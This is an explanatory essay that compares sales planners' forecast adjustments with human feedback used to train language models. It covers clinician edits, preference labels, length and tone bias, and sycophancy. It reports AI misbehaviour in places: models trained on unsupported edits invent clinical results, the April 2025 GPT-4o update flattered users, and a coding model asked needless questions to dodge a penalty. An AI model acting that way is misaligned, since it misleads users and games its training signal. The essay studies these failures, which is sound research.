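Companies have also begun to give the planner's task to language models. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, researchers at the travel company Trip.com describe an agent that starts from the forecast of TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. The agent can look up holidays, past sales and notes on its earlier revisions. It may multiply or shift the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the values for particular days, but it can't alter the sales history or the original forecast. It must record its evidence and confidence for every change, and it is instructed to leave the forecast alone if the original already reflects an event.

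The researchers tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one popular air route within China. Over the Spring Festival holiday in February 2026, the original forecast had a MAPE of 263%, because it stayed at the normal level while sales collapsed. The MAPE was 156% for Prophet, a forecasting tool that the researchers had supplied with holiday dates, and 33% for the agent's revised forecast.

To achieve this, the agent used sales from the matching days of the previous year's festival as its new forecast. The festival follows the lunar calendar, so its dates change each year. This method is sensible, but a short program could apply the same rule, and the comparison included neither such a program nor human planners. The result shows that the agent can repair a large and predictable fault in a forecast, which is much easier than improving a forecast that already accounts for holidays.

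A longer test covered 126 days and four holidays, and the agent had the lowest error of the three methods in each holiday period. The reported averages imply that on the other 106 days the agent's mean error was about 205 units, almost the same as the original forecast's 204, while Prophet's was about 153. All of the agent's improvement over the original forecast therefore came from the 20 holiday days. The agent avoided the many small, unnecessary changes that planners tend to make, but it left much of the error on ordinary days uncorrected.

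All the recorded holiday revisions also lowered the forecast, which is the kind of adjustment human planners make most successfully, so they don't show whether a language model would judge a promotion's effect any better than an optimistic product manager would.

The agent can also write itself a note once sales are known, to correct its approach next time. The researchers tried this over three ordinary weeks in January 2026. The agent's MAPE was slightly higher with its notes than without them in the second week (13.2% against 12.4%), but lower in the third (5.2% against 8.0%). By then, the notes showed that the original forecast had been too low two weeks in a row, and by more the second time. Two weeks on a single route are too few to show that the agent reliably learns from its corrections.

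## Corrections based on knowledge the system lacks

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a statistical model that predicts who will go to the cinema. However accurate the model is on average, anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg can be almost certain that they will stay at home. The model has no variable for broken legs, so it makes sense to overrule it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* lists a supply shortage, a recent change in trend and a planned promotion as possible equivalents in sales forecasting.

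Meehl's argument works only if the model lacks the fact, because correcting for a fact the model already includes counts it twice. The planners at the large European retailer made this mistake when they adjusted for weather and discounts that the machine-learning system already accounted for.

A broken leg is also an unusually easy case, because it is certain and it determines the outcome. A planner who hears that a competitor may raise prices has to judge whether the rumour is true, how much a price rise would change sales, and whether the system already accounts for it.

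### How much forecasters add

In 1990, Blattberg and Hoch compared managers' forecasts with those of statistical models in five companies. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, the two were about equally good, and combining them improved accuracy. On average, the managers' forecasts explained 25% of the variance that the models left unexplained.

If a model explains 60% of the variance in sales and managers explain a quarter of the remaining 40%, together they explain 70%. The typical error falls by only about 13%, because it is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance.

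Even this gain depends on giving the managers' knowledge the right weight. Suppose a set of adjustments explains 25% of the variance in the needed changes, so that the two have a correlation of 0.5. If both average zero and vary equally, R is also 0.5. Making the adjustments in full then leaves the mean squared error unchanged, while halving them lowers it by 25%.

The 25% may include more than private information, because managers could also have noticed patterns in past sales that the models missed. A 1988 study by Edmundson and colleagues compared practitioners who knew the products with others who knew only the industry, and found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate. However, the 2025 analysis of six company datasets found little sign that planners used private information well.

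In a 1996 laboratory study, Lim and O'Connor asked people to forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach and gave some of them temperature data. Participants relied more on the temperature when it predicted sales better, but they still used it less well than they could have and didn't improve with practice.

Forecasters find rumours harder to use than temperatures. In a 1998 experiment by Remus and colleagues, business students soon recognised false rumours about where a series was heading. But participants in a 2011 study by Goodwin and colleagues kept acting on rumours that were right 62.5% of the time and gave only the direction of a change. If all adjustments are the same size, at that accuracy each adjustment in the right direction has to reduce the error by 60% of its size to offset the error added by those in the wrong direction.

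### Promotions

Promotions are the main reason planners adjust forecasts. Simple forecasting software usually has no data on future promotions, so planners should be able to add useful information about them. But planners at the manufacturer Trapero and colleagues studied often made these adjustments too large.

In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran two experiments to look for a reason. They gave forecasters a baseline forecast and the average increase in sales from past promotions, along with other information in figures and words. The forecasters misinterpreted the extra information, and it distracted them from the average.

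Some of this information deserved very little weight. If 40 past promotions raised sales by an average of 50% and the latest one raised them by 80%, the average of all 41 is only 50.7%. Yet forecasters in practice mostly use the latest promotion, according to earlier research that Fildes and colleagues cite.

Other information may be relevant but have an unknown effect. A planner who learns that a celebrity will appear in the next promotion might forecast an increase of 80% instead of the usual 50%. But suppose half of the past promotions also featured celebrities, and sales rose by 60% with a celebrity and 40% without one. A planner who knows that a celebrity adds 20 points, and adds them to the 50% average, will forecast 70% when the right answer is 60%. The average already includes half of the celebrity effect, so the planner has counted that half twice.

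Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, simulated a British retailer's planning process in the laboratory and gave participants information of unknown quality. They relied mainly on the model's forecast but also reacted to overly optimistic statements. Even so, the results suggested that people could extract something useful from this information.

In a second experiment, Sroginis had participants break the information into parts with help from the software. Their forecasts became more accurate, and they made fewer and smaller adjustments. In the online experiment with Walmart sales, people did worst when they could adjust each part of the forecast separately, but they were changing the trend and the weekly cycle, which the software had already estimated from the data. Splitting up the task probably helps most when it directs people to information the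 software lacks.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) proposed a more direct way to do this. A company can ask people how much the system's forecast should change because of information the system doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast.

Suppose the system forecasts 500 units and a hospital has just told the planner that it will order 40 extra. If the company asks for a complete forecast, the planner may look at the sales graph, misjudge the normal level as 470, add 40 and answer 510. The planner's 30-unit error about the normal level then cancels most of the correction for the order. If the company asks only about the missing information, the planner can answer "40", and the final forecast is 540. The planner still needs to know what the system's forecast already includes, or they may count the same information twice.

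### Why a well-founded correction can be poor training data

A call from a hospital is the best kind of reason to adjust a forecast. But if the company trains its system on the adjustment, the training data will include the sales history and the extra 40 units but not the call. The system then has to learn when to add units by looking at sales histories, which look the same whether or not a hospital has called.

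Imagine 100 products with similar histories, whose forecasts are perfect except that they leave out tenders. Planners hear about tenders for ten of the products and correctly add 200 units to each of those forecasts. A model trained on these adjustments to minimise squared error has no data on tenders, so it learns to add 20 units to all 100 forecasts. If ten other products have tenders the following month, the total absolute error before anyone corrects the forecasts is 3,600 units, nearly double the 2,000 units for the untrained system.

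A language model can't spread a fact over many cases in this way, because a hospital summary either reports a blood-test result or doesn't. If clinicians often add results that weren't in the model's input, the model may learn to write plausible results that nobody measured. Training on these edits can therefore make later summaries less accurate, even when each edit improved the summary it was made in.

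### What clinicians add to AI drafts

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such edits are and what happens when a model learns from them. The researchers started with 30,000 anonymised US patient visits from 2023 to 2026, across more than 50 medical specialties. Software listened to each visit and drafted a note, which the clinician then edited. The researchers studied the section with the clinician's assessment and treatment plan.

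A language model split the changes in each note into single-purpose edits and marked those that the material given to the drafting software didn't support. It found at least one unsupported edit in 57% of the notes. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 20 and judged the model right in 80% of cases. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of 45.6% of notes.

The estimate depends on a check of only 20 cases, so sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to just over half. The check also doesn't appear to have covered unsupported edits that the model missed, and counting those would raise the estimate. Even a third would be a serious problem for a developer who planned to train on every edit.

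These edits may have been correct, since a clinician could have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague without the software recording it. The notes show that the software couldn't have derived the additions from the information it had, but they don't show how many of the additions were true.

### Training on the raw edits

The real notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They used 5,821 admissions and had three small open models draft the part of the discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. GPT-5.5, in place of a clinician, then edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary a real clinician had written for the same patient.

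The edits are semi-synthetic because a language model made them using facts from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of them and found all 25 reasonable. They judged that 21 matched the clinician's summary in content and that the other four didn't change the medical content.

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to produce its edited drafts and tested it on new patients. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the medical terms in its summaries matched those in the clinicians' summaries. Another, from 1 to 5, measured factual accuracy against the patient's earlier notes.

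| Model | Match with clinicians, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

All three models' summaries became more like what clinicians write but less faithful to the notes. Two other measures of faithfulness also fell significantly for every model. The researchers had removed unsupported details from the clinicians' versions for this test, but a developer who compared the summaries only with those versions would still have concluded that the training had worked.

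Nurse practitioners saw the same problem when they compared summaries from the original and trained models for ten patients, without knowing which was which. For eight of the patients, they thought the notes supported the original model's summary better.

The trained models also wrote more. Qwen's average summary grew from 109 words to 280, leaving more room for both useful and invented details.

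Jeong and colleagues also trained the models on summaries that clinicians had written themselves. The models again matched clinicians better and became less faithful to the notes, so the underlying cause wasn't peculiar to the simulated edits. Because people write from everything they know, training on any human text can make a model less faithful to its source if the model sees only part of what the writer saw.

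### Filtering out unsupported edits

Jeong and colleagues next had GPT-5.5 find and undo only the unsupported edits. After training on these filtered drafts, Gemma's accuracy score was about 3.2, well above its original 2.32. Qwen's was about 3.3, just below its original 3.39. Their match scores, 0.355 and 0.371, were almost as high as after training on the raw edits. Llama's match with clinicians also generally improved, with little or no loss of faithfulness.

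In the blind comparison, the nurse practitioners rated the filtered model's summaries as better supported than the original's for three patients, equally well supported for six and worse for one. Ten patients are too few to show that filtering removes all the harm, but the result is very different from the one with the raw edits.

A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal taste. Summaries produced with this filter were better supported than the original model's in five cases and worse in four. GPT-5.5 and the experts agreed on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts often disagreed among themselves, so the mixed result isn't surprising.

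GPT-5.5 was better at recognising unsupported edits. It agreed with clinicians' judgements on 75% to 80% of the edits checked, depending on which model had written the draft. The remaining errors matter. In a further test with Qwen, Jeong and colleagues removed only some of the edits that GPT-5.5 had marked as unsupported:

| Unsupported edits removed | Accuracy (1 to 5) | Match with clinicians |
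|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 0.380 |
| 30% | 2.21 | 0.382 |
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.372 |
| 75% | 2.72 | 0.376 |
| All | 3.32 | 0.371 |

The unsupported edits added almost nothing to the match with clinicians but accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Removing half of them recovered only a third as much accuracy as removing all of them, and removing the last quarter recovered more than 40% of the total. A filter that misses some unsupported edits is still useful, but the ones it misses may account for a disproportionate share of the lost accuracy.

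GPT-5.5 may also have had an unfair advantage because it was looking for its own edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy reached only about 2.9, which was still much better than after training on the raw edits.

The semi-synthetic data may also exaggerate the danger. GPT-5.5 classified about 28% of the edits to Llama's drafts as unsupported, or roughly seven per summary, whereas more than half of the real notes probably had no unsupported edits. Some edits may look unsupported only because the public database lacks records that the clinicians had at the time. Raw edits from a real product might therefore do less harm, but the two datasets contain different kinds of document, and nobody has published the same test on real edits.

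### Edits that express a preference

Earlier research on learning from edits mostly avoided this problem by simulating users whose edits were based on taste. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and an informal tone for emails to friends. After each substantial edit, the writing assistant wrote a description of the preference it inferred, then added that description to its prompt when it later worked on a similar document.

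This method reduced editing more than several alternatives did, without changing the model. A user can also read and correct a stored description such as "prefers short sentences". If the assistant concluded that a clinician "wants the latest potassium result", that description would be risky unless the assistant could look up the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that preferences may depend on information outside the context, but in their experiments the user's preferences depended only on the type of document, which the assistant could usually work out from the text.

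Misra and colleagues make a similar assumption in their mathematical analysis. If x is everything the model sees, and A and B are two possible texts, they assume that

P(user changes A to B | x) / P(user changes B to A | x) = π(B | x) / π(A | x)

where π is the probability that an ideal model would write the text. Edits therefore tend to lead towards the ideal text for x. The formula has no separate term for a fact that the user knows and the model can't see, so an edit based on such a fact counts as an improvement like any other.

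Their experiments did include one realistic flaw in the feedback. Some simulated users fixed only part of what they disliked, while others fixed all of it. Before training, the model's draft summaries needed edits equal to about 0.95 of their length. Training the model to imitate the thorough users' edited texts cut this to 0.54, but training it on the partly edited texts cut it only to 0.93.

Treating the half-finished edits as preference pairs worked somewhat better, at 0.83, and combining the two methods lowered the figure to 0.36. But on emails with half-finished edits, the combination did worse than preference pairs alone. The best way to use an edit therefore depends on how thorough the user was, which a developer may not know.

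None of these methods would obviously solve the clinical problem. If a clinician adds a blood result that the model couldn't have known, the edited text becomes the target in imitation training and the preferred text in preference training. Rewarding the model for drafts that need fewer edits could be worse, because a made-up result saves the clinician an edit whenever it happens to be right.

### Knowledge that applies again

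Professional translators also use information that a machine translation system may lack, but much of it can be reused. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset from Duke University and the translation company Welocalize, contains 206,983 human corrections to machine translations of marketing texts from English into seven languages. The translators could consult glossaries, lists of words to leave in English and other reference material. For example, they corrected a German translation that had rendered a business "pitch" as tar.

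A glossary entry applies to every later document for the same client, so a model can reasonably learn it from past corrections. The researchers gave each language model 20 corrected translations of similar passages and asked it to improve a new translation. They tested eight models, all now old. GPT-4o was the most consistent, improving on the original translations in six of the seven languages, while three other models did so in four languages. Some models found more of the passages that needed correction than GPT-4o did, but they also changed many that didn't, much as sales planners adjust forecasts they should have left alone.

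Learning from corrections is reasonable when the missing knowledge is stable and the model can identify where it applies, as with the average effect of a promotion or a client's preferred terms. Training on similar corrections, however many, can't supply knowledge of a tender announced last week or a result from this morning's blood test.

### Supplying the input, filtering the edit or asking

If the missing knowledge is in a database, the best remedy is usually to give it to the system. Abolghasemi, Eshragh and colleagues (2019), in *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events*, did this for promotions at two large Australian food and drink companies. Their model sorted past combinations of promotions by how much they had raised sales and included these effects in the forecast. It was more accurate than the companies' existing process, which relied heavily on judgement. Planners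 could then concentrate on less regular events, such as a sudden change in the weather.

People can also choose which inputs to add to a model, but their choices need checking. At the retailer that Sroginis studied, planners could add variables for special events to the forecasting model instead of changing individual forecasts. One new variable can improve forecasts for many products at once. The planners could identify important variables, but they added variables inconsistently and far too often, so the forecasts improved less than expected. A company should therefore test each proposed variable on past sales before keeping it.

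For a clinical assistant, the equivalent is access to the latest test results. The input then supports the result the clinician added, so a developer can safely keep the edit for training. This works only for recorded facts, so it can't help when an edit relies on something said in a corridor.

Filtering requires no new data, and a developer can apply it to edits collected years ago. It stops the model from learning to invent facts, but it doesn't give the model the missing facts, so clinicians will have to keep adding them.

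A model could instead learn to ask for the information it lacks. An edit that the model's inputs don't support is unsafe to copy, but it shows what kind of fact was missing. If clinicians often add test results that arrived after the last note, a developer could replace those results in the training text with a question about recent tests. The model would then draft what its inputs support and ask the person only for the rest, which would apply Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's idea to writing.

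Jeong and colleagues didn't test this, so the case for it is inferred from forecasting. Another problem is that a busy clinician won't answer ten questions per note. Cursor's coding model learned to ask unnecessary questions when doing so helped it avoid a penalty, so a developer would have to reward only questions whose answers change the draft. The method also depends on recognising unsupported edits, and GPT-5.5 was wrong about one in every four or five.

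## Weak preferences and shared bias in preference labels

A preference label holds much less information than an edit, but the forecasting records suggest how it might go wrong. Planners' small adjustments were in the wrong direction more often than their large ones, so annotators' slight preferences should be less reliable than their strong ones. Planners raised forecasts too far, so annotators' errors should also lean one way instead of cancelling out. Planners were better at cutting forecasts than at raising them, so critical judgements should be more accurate than approving ones. These predictions rest only on analogy until someone tests them directly on AI feedback.

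### Slight and strong preferences

Detailed figures on preference strength come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early generation of its open models. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers and had to choose one. They also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, a category that included "unsure". Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It then checked how often each model preferred the same answer as the annotator in comparisons it hadn't been trained on:

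| Annotator's preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The models matched the annotators' weakest labels only slightly more often than chance, which would be half the time. This resembles the pattern in the forecasting records, but there, researchers could check the adjustments against actual sales. Meta compared a model's choice with a person's, and either could be wrong.

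Suppose that the label is right with probability p, the reward model is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If the helpfulness model were right 90% of the time on all pairs, the strongest labels would be right about 88% of the time and the weakest about 56%. But the model probably finds close pairs harder too. If it were right on only 60% of them, the weakest labels would be right nearly three-quarters of the time. The table alone can't show how much of the decline is due to the labels. Meta also reports that annotators agreed with each other more often when the answers were clearly different. This is better evidence about the labels because it doesn't depend on the model.

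More recent data seem to show an even clearer pattern. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) hid one annotator's judgement on each HelpSteer3 pair and looked at cases where the other annotators all favoured the same answer. The hidden annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their preference was weak and every time when it was stronger.

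However, the perfect agreement follows from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. They kept three judgements per pair and dropped any pair where these differed by more than two points, such as one with +2, +2 and −1. In the published data, annotators can disagree about which response is better only if all three chose "slightly better", as with +1, +1 and −1. The test therefore could not have found disagreement about strong preferences, however common it was before the cleaning.

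The same filter affects the headline figure for agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They credit this partly to removing outliers and pairs with large disagreements, so the figure is a poor guide to how often two annotators agree when they first see a pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a kappa of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer separately and the researchers worked out preferences from the difference.

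The meaning of "slightly" can also vary between groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3, labels from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better" in either direction, while those from Translated's clustered around no difference. A developer who discarded all slight preferences would therefore lose a larger share of the multilingual data, which Translated supplied, than of the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their annotators differently or that Translated's prompts were easier.

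The evidence supports the prediction that slight preferences are less reliable, although the best of it is from 2023. Strong preferences are probably more reliable mainly because the comparisons are easier. Wang and colleagues tied the strength of a preference to the difference in helpfulness, and reserved "slightly better" for differences that were minor or a matter of taste. The usual explanation in forecasting is that planners need a good reason before risking a large change, but this probably doesn't apply to annotators, who risk little by clicking "much better". Planners may also have had easier judgments to make, since the direction of a large change in demand is easier to judge, but the company records can't separate that effect from the effect of better information.

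### Choosing between near-equal answers

Neither Meta's annotators nor NVIDIA's could declare a tie. Lambert notes that a rating scale with an even number of points rules out ties, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, allows them.

An annotator who has to choose between two equally good answers must base the choice on something other than quality. If annotators choose at random across 100 such pairs, they will pick the longer answer in about half of them, so a reward model won't learn anything about length from the labels. This random label error differs from one judgement to the next and cancels out over many labels.

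But suppose they choose the longer answer 60 times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit gives longer answers a score advantage of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, even though none of them was better. This is a shared bias, an error that most people make in the same direction. More labels of the same kind would only make the reward model's estimate of this false advantage more precise.

A small adjustment can make a forecast only slightly less accurate. Preference data often lack this safeguard. When a developer reduces every label to "chosen" and "rejected", a mistaken "slightly better" counts as much as a mistaken "much better".

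Wang and colleagues told annotators to slightly prefer the shorter answer when they considered two answers tied. This consistently biases ties towards shorter answers, the opposite of the usual bias towards longer ones. Wang and colleagues also left a pair out of reward-model training if its average judgement rounded to zero. According to the counts in Khorasani and colleagues, this removes 5.6% of the HelpSteer3 training comparisons. But if all three annotators think the answers are equal and choose the shorter one, as instructed, the tie stays in the data as a unanimous preference.

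Meta later went further. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained on pairs whose chosen answer annotators had marked as "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar answers. Discarding pairs becomes more expensive as models improve, because more of the paid labels are near-ties. *Llama 2* reports that the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels grew as the model improved over successive rounds of collection. Developers of today's much stronger models probably see even more near-ties, unless they choose prompts or answers that make the comparison easier.

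Another option is to keep the weak labels but require a smaller gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers when the preference is weaker. Khorasani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. On 800 test prompts, it beat a model trained with ordinary DPO about 65% of the time, and its answers were shorter on average. But the method also corrected for answer length and estimated a separate level of uncertainty for each prompt, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the use of preference strength. Another reward model judged the answers, and it may have biases of its own.

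### Why more annotators don't always help

If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, a majority of five will be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if a confident tone gives each annotator a 60% chance of picking the worse answer, then by the same arithmetic a majority of 101 will pick the worse answer about 98% of the time.

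*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which checks based on agreement would not detect. The HelpSteer3 filter has a related weakness, because it may discard the judgement of the only annotator who noticed a mistake.

Annotators may also share an assumption about what they are judging, much as the retailer's planners were estimating stock needs when others expected a sales forecast. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes should prefer the long one. A car trained on the first person's labels may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.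 In a study, Dandekar and colleagues significantly changed participants' preferences by changing what they believed about an agent's abilities.

### Length and formatting

People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in each part of HelpSteer3:

| Part of the dataset | Extra length | Extra bold text | Extra list items |
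|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.7% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| Science and engineering | 10.6% | 43.3% | 18.0% |
| Code | 19.4% | 64.7% | 31.8% |
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 76.5% | 6.9% |

(Each figure shows how much more the preferred answers contained, on average.)

These differences don't prove that the annotators were wrong, because a longer answer may be more complete. Wang and colleagues also told annotators to value useful explanations and readable formatting, and to check that code had enough comments, so some of the preference for length and structure reflects the instructions. But the instructions also said that length should rarely matter in itself.

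Pairs with a known right answer provide a better test. The RM-Bench benchmark pairs correct answers with versions containing deliberately inserted errors, each in a concise and a verbose form. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the general, science and code labels. When both answers were concise, it scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When only the incorrect answer was verbose, this fell to 59.8%. For a reward model trained on the multilingual labels, which favoured length much less, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

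This suggests that the first model learned from the English-language labels to treat length itself as a sign of quality. But training can magnify a bias in the labels, so the annotators may have been less biased toward length than the model was.

People's stated reasons are a weak check on this kind of bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons NVIDIA's annotators gave for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The paper concludes that the annotation instructions kept annotators focused on substance. But people can be swayed by an answer's appearance without noticing, or may leave out a reason that sounds superficial. The pharmaceutical company's official reason for its adjustments was a similarly poor guide to what happened in its meetings.

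### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of model answers by adding hidden instructions to prompts, either to answer cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, or to answer with authority. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the model made, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

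The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially when the answer sounded assertive. They reported a higher rate of factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Better answers might also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings. The error judgements are stronger evidence because the researchers could compare them with their own careful checks.

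Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less, perhaps because they take effort to find. The models are now old and the crowdworkers weren't specialists, so the size of these effects may be different today, but their direction should be the same whenever confidence is easier to judge than accuracy.

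This also suggests that length, formatting and tone bias annotators for a different reason than the one that biases sales forecasts, though the pattern is similar. Planners overestimate the effect of promotions at least partly because they or their colleagues want high sales. A paid annotator has no obvious reason to want a long or confident answer to be correct, but these features are easier to see than mistakes.

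### Agreement with the user

Agreement could have a more similar cause, because users often want to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how agreement influences labels. The researchers predicted which of two answers people had preferred from features such as whether each answer matched the user's beliefs. The predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

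Agreement is appropriate, though, when the user's claim is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement in three public datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices that crowdworkers made for Anthropic, Chatbot Arena contains votes from its visitors, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, which its creators designed to capture differences in values.

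A language model judged whether each of the user's claims was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On a test set of 299 answers, its verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched that of most human judges 92% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then took the share of comparisons in which people had preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they had preferred the less agreeable one:

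| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

The average effect is modest. In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which developers should want.

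However, Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or personal claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that challenged them. High stakes didn't have a consistent effect either. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Averaging all human feedback would hide these differences, just as a company-wide average hid opposite habits among forecasters at the German pharmaceutical company.

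*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the bias. An annotator may prefer an answer that spares the user's feelings, even without sharing the user's view. The car-parts managers did something similar when they gave independent shop owners what they wanted, although an annotator usually doesn't meet the user. Or the annotator may share the user's mistaken belief, in which case the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

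The results for invalid moral claims fit this second explanation. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to questions they typed themselves, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF crowdworkers as playing a user. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and people, so the comparison can't establish the cause. A developer could test the explanation by having the prompt's author and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers. Lambert points out that permanently separating prompt writing from judging would be awkward for long conversations, which need someone to reply in real time.

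Overall, the evidence supports the prediction that annotators' errors are biased in one direction, most clearly for length and tone. For agreement with the user, the bias depends heavily on who gives the labels and what they are asked. People who judge answers to their own questions may be biased by something like the planners' optimism, but researchers have not yet established this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

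Users' ratings can influence a model even when they are only one part of the training signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

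This was OpenAI's early assessment. The company didn't publish results for the same update without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who clicks thumbs-up as soon as they receive advice can't yet know how well it will work.

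OpenAI's checks also failed. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage.

A check is most useful when its errors are unlikely to match those of the thing it checks. The trial with users and the new reward both depended partly on what people liked at the time, so a flattering model would tend to do well on both. Similarly, the supervisors who reviewed planners' revisions were too optimistic, like the planners.

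### Criticism and approval

The prediction about critical judgements is hard to apply to preference labels, because choosing answer A over answer B both approves of A and criticises B. It makes more sense for judgements of a single answer, such as a thumbs-down or a note that a statement is false.

OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That fits the prediction, but the company gives no figures and doesn't say how often a thumbs-up is deserved. Users may also click thumbs-down because a model has correctly contradicted them, and in those cases criticism would be less accurate than praise.

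Hosking and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, so they were too generous overall, but this doesn't show that the errors they did report were real. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error and annotators flag 10 answers. If all 10 flags are correct, 10 of the 90 approved answers contain an error. If only five are correct, half of the flags are wrong and 15 of the 90 approved answers contain an error. The reported error rate is 10% in both cases.

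Some of the crowdworkers' criticism was clearly unfounded. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different prompt, to check that they were paying attention. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and internal contradictions in them, neither of which should depend on the prompt. They had apparently decided that the answer was bad and then judged everything about it more harshly. Their excessive suspicion of cautious answers suggests the same tendency.

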